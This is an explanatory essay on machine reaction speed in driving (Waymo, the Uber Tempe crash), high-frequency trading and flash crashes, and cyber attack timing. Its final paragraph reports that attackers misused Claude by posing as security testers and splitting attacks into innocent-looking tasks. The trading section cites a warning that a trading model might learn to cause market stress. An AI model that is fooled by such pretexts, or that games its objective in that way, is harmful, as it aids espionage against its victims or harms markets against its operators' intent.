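Driving is the largest test so far of whether fast, tireless perception prevents harm outside games. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles. These cars can watch in every direction at once and start braking sooner than a person can. They have a much better crash record than human drivers, but faster reactions probably explain only part of the difference.

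### Timing a driver's reaction

In a laboratory, researchers measure reaction time from a light or sound to the press of a button, but on a road there is often no clear signal to measure from. If a car in the next lane drifts slowly sideways, a driver may notice it, assume it will straighten up, and brake only when it crosses the line. The driver's reaction time could be half a second if measured from the crossing, or three seconds if measured from the start of the drift.

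Older methods used fixed response times for drivers, such as about 0.7 seconds for an expected event and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Waymo (2022) pointed out that these methods tend to predict responses that are too late when a situation develops quickly and too early when it develops slowly.

Waymo's researchers instead start the clock when the driver first sees evidence that conflicts with what they expected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as a gradual build-up of this surprising evidence. The time it takes to build up is the *ramp-up time*. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the researchers fitted a straight line to the response times of drivers who had their eyes on the road:

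response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The term a is the delay when the hazard is obvious at once, and b is the extra delay for each second the evidence takes to build up (the ramp-up time). The ramp-up time is close to zero when a child runs into the road, but may be several seconds when a car drifts. Lowering a makes the model driver react faster, much like choosing a quicker percentile of the population.

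A driver can have a long response time without being slow to notice a hazard. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who notice an oncoming car and wait before responding. Waiting can be sensible, since the other driver may still return to the correct lane.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its model of a human driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This modelled driver is never drunk or looking at a phone. Comparing an automated car with NIEON therefore removes most of the machine's advantage in attention and leaves its advantages in speed, sensing and choice of manoeuvre.

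In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's system in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash without needing an urgent evasive manoeuvre. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of crashes.

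Fast reactions had little to do with the first result, because a car that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit doesn't create the emergency. Only the second result measures how well the system responds to one, and NIEON is a useful comparison for that.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, makes this comparison on a smaller set of crashes. Waymo announced in 2022 that NIEON avoided 62.5% of them and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while its own system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. A sober person watching the road would therefore have avoided most of these crashes with ordinary human reactions. The machine's other advantages together added 12.5 percentage points to the share of crashes avoided. The sample is too small to give this figure much weight, and Waymo developed both the system and the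 model driver.

### Crash rates on real roads

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The table shows Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile.

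| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

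Counting crashes fairly was the hardest part, because until June 2025 Waymo had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The IIHS researchers read 736 reports on automated cars from all companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of cases. These judgements are subjective, but the police were involved much more often in the crashes the researchers counted than in those they left out.

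Waymo's more recent figures, covering all 271.3 million miles, show 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. There were about three of these more serious crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Because the number is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, accounting for chance alone. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues, whose 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

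The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and raised the human figure to allow for unreported injuries. Waymo's comparison is probably closer to like-for-like, but it relies on more assumptions. With either benchmark, Waymo's cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers.

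Several other objections affect what the numbers mean:

- About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes involving driverless cars and human drivers cause injury.
- Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.
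- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating it doesn't show that a machine drives better than a careful person.
- Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none could easily be luck.

Empty cars can't explain the whole benefit, because there were also fewer crashes and fewer injuries to people outside the car. By Waymo's count, its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where average drivers would have had 93.

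### Which advantage prevents the crashes?

A car's stopping distance shows how much a fast reaction is worth:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 20 metres per second (45 mph), hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres. A person who responds in 1.5 seconds travels 30 metres before braking starts, and a machine that responds in 0.3 seconds travels 6. The person stops after 59 metres and the machine after 35. If the person had already slowed to 15 metres per second, they would stop after 39 metres, only 4 more than the machine. A person who looks at a phone for five seconds at the original speed travels 100 metres before noticing anything. Slowing down beforehand can therefore make up for most of the machine's faster reaction, and a lapse of attention can add much more distance than a slow reaction does.

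Quick braking should matter most in rear-end crashes, and Waymo's crash record is consistent with this. Its cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. A car can't do much about the driver behind it, however fast it reacts, and Waymo's cars were hit from behind only 40% less often, with a confidence interval that just includes no difference.

Jang found a similar pattern across all the companies that run driverless cars. Each rear-end crash between two human drivers has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the ratio for people is 1. Driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind only about 0.12 times for each time they were hit (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The IIHS estimate suggests that driverless cars are also hit from behind less often than people are. This is evidence against the possibility that the ratio is low because they brake abruptly and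 cause others to run into them.

Human-driven cars with automatic braking provide a cleaner test. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with only a collision warning hit the vehicle in front 27% less often than similar cars without one. Cars with both a warning and automatic emergency braking did so 50% less often. The warning mainly corrects inattention and leaves the driver to brake, so the faster response seems to account for the additional 23 percentage points. But the benefit depends on what the sensors can detect. In 2022 Cicchino found that automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians by 27% overall, but made no clear difference on unlit roads at night.

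Waymo's cars avoid far more crashes than automatic braking alone does. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers overall, and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. This implies that the newest cars had only about 14% fewer claims than average. People may drive new cars differently, but fast, last-moment automatic intervention apparently prevented only a small share of the crashes that Waymo avoids.

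Much of the rest probably comes from paying constant attention and not creating danger. Eric Teoh, the lead author of the IIHS study, told Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get distracted or drunk, that none had run off the road into trees, and that, as far as IIHS knows, they don't speed. The 85% fall in single-vehicle crashes fits this explanation, since most such crashes begin with a mistake by the driver.

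All-round sensing is harder to assess. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for average drivers. Seeing in every direction must help there, but stopping at red lights also helps. Jang also found that driverless cars were often already stationary when another vehicle hit them. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. The driverless cars may have detected the danger early and stopped, or they may spend more time waiting.

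Researchers could separate these advantages as they did in games. In simulated crash scenarios, they could delay an automated car's reactions by one second, or block its view to the rear, and count how many more crashes it has. Without such a test, the evidence roughly suggests that attention and caution matter more than reaction speed for crashes as a whole, and that speed matters most when something appears suddenly at close range.

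### Five seconds of wrong answers

These advantages all depend on the car correctly interpreting what it detects. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The car had a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them failed. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. A computer needs a tiny fraction of that time to react.

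| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Driving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
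| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement by combining its recent positions with a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new object that had not yet moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian, since its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

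When the software finally recognised the emergency, it paused for one second before responding. Uber's engineers had programmed the pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. The software was designed to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

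The pause was needed because the machine's perception was unreliable, and it removed the machine's speed advantage. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to roughly 17 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher. A correct prediction three seconds earlier would have left enough room to stop, even with a human response time of 1.5 seconds.

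The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably too optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, a simpler system that braked for anything it recognised on a collision course might well have saved her. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact.

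### More recent failures

Current systems are much better, but they still make mistakes that fast reactions can't correct. Teoh and colleagues mention a crash in which a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The NTSB began investigating it in 2026. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. In Waymo's model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

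If that is right, fast braking probably prevented a worse injury. But the modeled driver starts from the same speed as the automated car, so the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was too fast. A careful person who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might have been driving at 10 mph.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In the Atlanta incident that led federal regulators to open an investigation, the car had plenty of time to react and first stopped, but then wrongly decided to drive around the front of the bus.

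## What happens when trading machines react to one another faster than people can?

Trading programs deal mostly with other programs. *High-frequency trading* (HFT) firms use them to place, change and cancel huge numbers of orders, and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Automation has made trading cheaper overall, but it has also produced crashes that began and ended within minutes.

### Why microseconds matter

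A market maker is a trader that offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. Its offers become outdated whenever news changes what the share is worth.

Suppose a market maker in London offers a share at £10.00, and a price jump in Chicago implies that it is now worth £10.02. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker avoids losing 2 pence per share. Otherwise, the first firm to accept gains 2 pence per share and the other firms get nothing. They all saw the same public information and drew the same conclusion, so the winner's only advantage is speed, and a lead of a few microseconds (millionths of a second) is enough.

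Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. It is hard to measure because public trading records leave out the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) got around this problem by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and at least one failed.

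A typical large British share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's lead over the next participant was most often 5 to 10 microseconds. A person needs about 23,000 times as long as that to press a button when a light appears. Light travels only 1.5 to 3 km during the winner's lead, which is why firms pay to put their computers inside the exchange's building. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a rival's but still won because of small random delays in the exchange's own computers.

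Each race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.5 basis points, or £50 on a trade of £1 million, and that removing them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Extending the British results to all the world's stock markets suggests that races are worth about $5 billion a year, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's.

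Trading firms' spending on speed is largely wasteful. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm is better off being fast, whatever its rivals do, but when they all buy faster equipment, their chances are the same as before.

Some firms also receive information sooner. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that subscribers to US exchanges' own data feeds saw a new price within tens of microseconds, while users of the combined public feed saw it after about 1,128 microseconds in 2015 and 2016. The public feed has since become faster. Because of this perception advantage, a trader who relies on the slower feed may agree to a price that others already know is wrong.

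### How small errors grow

Losing a race costs money but doesn't by itself destabilise a market. Feedback between programs is a bigger danger, and a simple model shows how much speed matters to it. If a disturbance starts at size x₀ and each round of reactions enlarges it by a fraction g, its size after n rounds is

xₙ = x₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

If each round of reactions enlarges a disturbance by 10% (g = 0.1), 100 rounds multiply it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. An error that moves a price by 0.001% would grow into a move of about 14%. This takes one second if each round takes 10 ms, compared with 100 minutes if people make the decisions and each round takes a minute.

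The growth is also hard to notice until late. Halfway through, after 50 rounds, the price has moved by only 0.12%, which looks like ordinary noise. That leaves 50 minutes to investigate in the slow version but only half a second in the fast version, slightly less than people needed on average in the letter test. This is also why flash crashes are a common analogy for accidental escalation between automated weapons.

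However, speed doesn't make the disturbance grow. If each round shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 rounds, and fast machines reach that point in a second instead of 100 minutes. Disturbances in markets usually shrink, because a price that falls too far attracts buyers. Real markets are also less regular than the model, since traders run out of money or stop trading. The model is useful mainly because it separates two things a regulator could change, the length of each round and the growth per round. If the growth is cut from 10% to 1%, the disturbance after 100 rounds is 2.7 times its original size instead of 13,800 times.

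### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall or the recovery. The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading by individual accounts.

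| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund's program starts selling futures |
| About 2:41 | The steepest fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:49 | Accenture shares, worth about $40, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | Futures are back near their earlier price |

Prices were already unusually volatile that day when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

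This rule could create feedback. High volume normally suggests that many buyers are available, but it can also come from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If volume doubles for that reason, the program sells twice as much even though there are no new buyers. The joint report describes such a period just before the pause. In 14 seconds, HFT firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

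The fast traders could not absorb a sale of this size. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts, out of more than 15,000, as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 by the time of the pause. By then, offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

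Safety measures that were sensible for each firm also left fewer buyers in the market. According to the joint report, many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk.

Individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. With no ordinary buyers left, some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", token offers to buy at absurd prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

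### Who or what caused it?

The joint report centred its explanation on the fund's sale in a market already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton read the report as showing that there was "no one culprit". In the later published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders had behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' buying or selling and price changes did not change significantly during the crash.

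The fast traders may still have done harm, because a habit that causes no trouble in a deep market can do damage in a thin one. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price fell much further. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the heavy selling made it worse. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although the data cannot show what would have happened without these traders.

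In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) states that his orders that day were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. His program changed them more than 81,000 times to keep their prices slightly too high for buyers to accept. Sarao admitted contributing to the order imbalance, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

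The evidence that Sarao was the main cause is weak. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full list of orders at one-millisecond intervals and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some programs were watching his orders and withdrew from the market because of them. But they found that the fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash.

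Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, point to a different weakness, in the link between the futures and share markets. Normally, when futures become cheaper than the shares they track, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, so buyers in the share market indirectly absorb some of the selling in futures. The paper's analysis suggests that this link broke down, so the fund had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. This fits with the joint report's account, because a large sale does more damage when there are fewer buyers.

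The effect of the five-second pause is uncertain too. The exchange's software stopped trading because completing the waiting orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, and the price began to rise almost immediately.

Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible reason for the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the same index had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling those reports as late, and prices recovered straight afterwards. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they knew which reports were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that the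 pause was also necessary.

The flash crash doesn't quite match the one-second feedback model, because people had minutes to react. That was enough time to press a button, but not to work out why prices were falling or to agree on a response across dozens of firms and exchanges.

### Price jumps too short for people

Some price jumps end before anyone can respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds.

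The sizes of the longer jumps followed a power law, a regular statistical pattern, but the pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included jumps lasting less than about a second. They took this as a sign that the market has an all-machine phase at speeds too fast for people to take part.

One theory is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. To react quickly, a program has to be simple and can use only a little recent history. In the theory's model, a program that uses the last m price movements, each up or down, has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies to choose from. With m = 3, there are 16, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy and would often buy or sell together. With m = 10, there are 2,048, and few traders would share one. The typical size of price swings grows in proportion to the number of traders when strategies are crowded, but only with the square root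 of that number when they aren't.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that single large orders can explain many of these jumps. A large order, even one placed by a person, can use up all the offers at the best price, then the next best, and so on. This produces the rapid series of worsening prices that Johnson and colleagues' definition requires, without any programs reacting to one another.

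Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 price jumps in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, the largest single step moved the price by at least 0.5%, which they attribute to one large order. In 40% of the falls and 45% of the rises, that step alone was big enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. Shares with few waiting orders were more vulnerable. Goldman Sachs had 124 jumps in 2008, while Apple, whose shares had many more waiting orders, had nine.

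Other studies also point to causes besides feedback. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame US rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They single out a type of order that uses up the offers on one exchange without waiting to check for better prices elsewhere. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compares several years and concludes that a shortage of waiting orders is the dominant factor.

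The critics are probably right that most of these jumps can be explained without a chain of machine reactions, but their evidence doesn't rule one out in the rest. Braun and colleagues used data with times recorded only to the nearest second, and a program could have placed a large order as easily as a person. Fast traders may also have made the market thin by withdrawing their offers.

Whatever the cause, nobody could intervene during a jump, and prices did not always recover afterwards. About a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after one trade, but in about 30% the price had regained less than a fifth of the change even after dozens of trades. Someone who sold at the bottom could therefore lose money even when the jump had no wider consequences.

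### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A single firm can badly damage itself even without machines reacting to one another. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second.

The SEC's investigation found that a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still had a function the firm no longer used, and the new orders switched it on. The function was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but years earlier engineers had moved the code that counted them, so it kept sending orders. It produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

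Knight's staff had time to react but did not understand the problem. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. A simple automatic limit on the firm's total trading could have stopped the losses before anyone found the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind.

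### Halts, price limits and batch auctions

Regulators and exchanges have tried several ways of slowing or stopping trading. A *trading halt* stops all trades for a set time. A *price limit* lets trading continue, but only within a certain range. Both can act as circuit breakers, since they take effect automatically, without anyone having to notice the problem.

The pause of May 2010 covered only futures, which is one reason Accenture could trade at one cent minutes later. The SEC told Congress that month that it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Under the system that later replaced those pauses, large US shares can normally move only 5% from their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Except near the end of the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole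 market for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall halts it for another 15.

Results since then are mixed:

- In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted US trading on four days. The fall never reached 13% on any of them, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.
- On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 halts in 471 US shares and funds. When many of a fund's shares are not trading, it is hard to calculate what the fund is worth, so the halts may have prolonged some of the confusion.
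- In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January the market reached the second limit within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, probably because investors rushed to sell before it closed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

Halts therefore seem to work best when a shortage of buyers or a technical fault has moved the price, as in May 2010, because a pause gives buyers time to return. A halt can't remove the reason for selling when investors have real bad news, and people who see a limit coming may even sell faster.

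Batch auctions limit the speed race between trading machines. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as 100 ms, and then carries out all possible trades at one price. Orders within a batch compete on price, so arriving first no longer helps. With 100 ms batches, a lead of 10 microseconds matters only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of a batch, which happens about one time in 10,000.

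Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of a 17% saving applies to a market design of this kind, but they calculated it from continuous trading, so it does not show how traders would adapt to auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange showed that auctions are practical on a large exchange by running them every five seconds for several years, but it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

Batch auctions would also slow feedback between programs. If the programs can trade with one another only every 100 ms, the 100 rounds in the model take at least ten seconds instead of one. That leaves enough time for an automatic halt, and perhaps for a person to press a stop button, but not for anyone to find out what went wrong. Unlike a halt, auctions don't stop the disturbance from growing.

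### Forced selling in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock and have no shared circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after US President Donald Trump announced new 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, the exchanges closed more than $19 billion of customers' bets within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest such total on record.

Most of these customers had borrowed to increase their bets. Someone who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin shortly before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down a little, which may force the software to sell the next customer's bitcoin, as in the feedback model with a positive g.

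On Binance, the largest exchange, the software made matters worse by valuing customers' deposits of USDe, a digital token meant to stay close to $1, at Binance's own market price. That price briefly fell to about 65 cents while the token stayed near $1 elsewhere, so the software treated some customers as nearly bankrupt and closed their bets. Binance later compensated many of them. The tariff announcement would have lowered prices anyway, but the automatic selling probably made the fall much deeper.

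Regulators worry that newer AI could cause similar chains of selling in ordinary markets. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using the same few models or the same data might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this. In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament criticised the Bank, the government and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed for AI.

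These warnings are mostly about what AI might do, while the crashes above involved much simpler programs. Language models are too slow for races decided by microseconds, so a firm is more likely to use one to choose what to buy or sell over hours or days, or to write the code that trades quickly. If many firms rely on the same model for either purpose, they could produce the crowding that Johnson and colleagues described, even though each model can consider far more information than the simple programs in their theory.

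## Does machine speed favour cyber attackers or defenders?

An attack on a computer network can last from minutes to months, much longer than the microseconds over which trading programs compete. Many attacks begin with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend. Someone finds the flaw and develops an *exploit*, a way of taking advantage of it. An attacker uses the exploit to enter a network and then spreads to more valuable computers. The defenders have to detect the intruder, and the software's maker has to write a fix, or *patch*, which every user must then install.

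Computers have shortened most of these steps for both sides. The main exception is installing the patch, which still takes organisations more than a month. For now, machine speed seems to help attackers more, mainly against victims that leave known flaws unfixed or fail to notice intruders.

### How long each step takes

The most detailed figures come from companies that investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) publishes similar figures from its own work. Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, so they have an interest in stressing speed. The telecoms company Verizon combines data from many contributors, and its latest report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

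| Step | Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Mean time from the release of a patch to the first attack | −7 days (2025) | 63 days (2018) |
| Hand-off | Median time before one criminal group passes its access to another | 22 seconds (2025) | Over 8 hours (2022) |
| Spread | Average time from entry to reaching another computer | 29 minutes (2025) | About 48 minutes (2024) |
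| Detection | Median time before the victim learns of the intruder | 14 days (2025) | 146 days (2015) |
| Repair | Time to fix a serious flaw completely | 43 days (2026 report) | 32 days (2025 report) |

The exploitation figure is negative because attacks now begin, on average, a week before a patch exists. It doesn't measure how quickly attackers react to news of a flaw. If they exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean would be −7 days, even though the second attack took more than two weeks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* traces the figure back to 2018, and part of its fall since then may come from attackers using more *zero-days*, flaws they exploit before the maker has a fix.

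The 22-second hand-off comes from preparation and doesn't require anyone to react that quickly. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others, who may encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so little is left to hand over.

*Breakout time* is security companies' term for how long an intruder takes to spread from the first compromised machine to others. CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes, in which an analyst on duty could respond, but its fastest case took 27 seconds, too little time for a person to react. In another case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of entry.

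However, spreading quickly helps an intruder only if someone is about to respond. The median *dwell time*, the time an intruder goes undetected, is about 700 times the average breakout time. An intruder who needed a day to spread would do just as well as a faster one if the victim took two weeks to notice. Some attackers gain from being slow. Mandiant reported a median dwell time of 122 days in espionage cases, which depend on staying hidden. Detection has improved greatly since 2015, as SecurityWeek notes, but it got slightly worse in each of the last two years.

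Repair is getting slower as well. The 43 days in the table come from Verizon's data, as quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The centre calls the figure a mean, while Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* describes the same 11-day rise as a change in the median. Tenable sells software for finding unpatched flaws. Combining this figure with the one for exploitation gives a rough idea of how long a flaw stays open to attack:

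exposure = time of repair − time of first attack = 43 − (−7) = 50 days

The two averages cover different sets of flaws, so this is only an illustration of how much more a defender could gain from faster repair than an attacker could from more speed. The exposure would rise from 50 days to 57 if attacks began another week earlier, and fall to 14 if organisations installed patches within a week.

Most of these changes don't seem to result from AI. Exploiting flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, accounting for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Verizon's researchers blame organisations' failure to keep up with patching more than attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Kutscher likewise writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. CrowdStrike attributes faster breakouts more to AI,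 but the fact that breakout times fell while attackers adopted AI doesn't show that AI caused the fall.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

AI has already done most of the work in some real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude models against about 30 organisations. The operators pretended to work for a security firm that was testing defences and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

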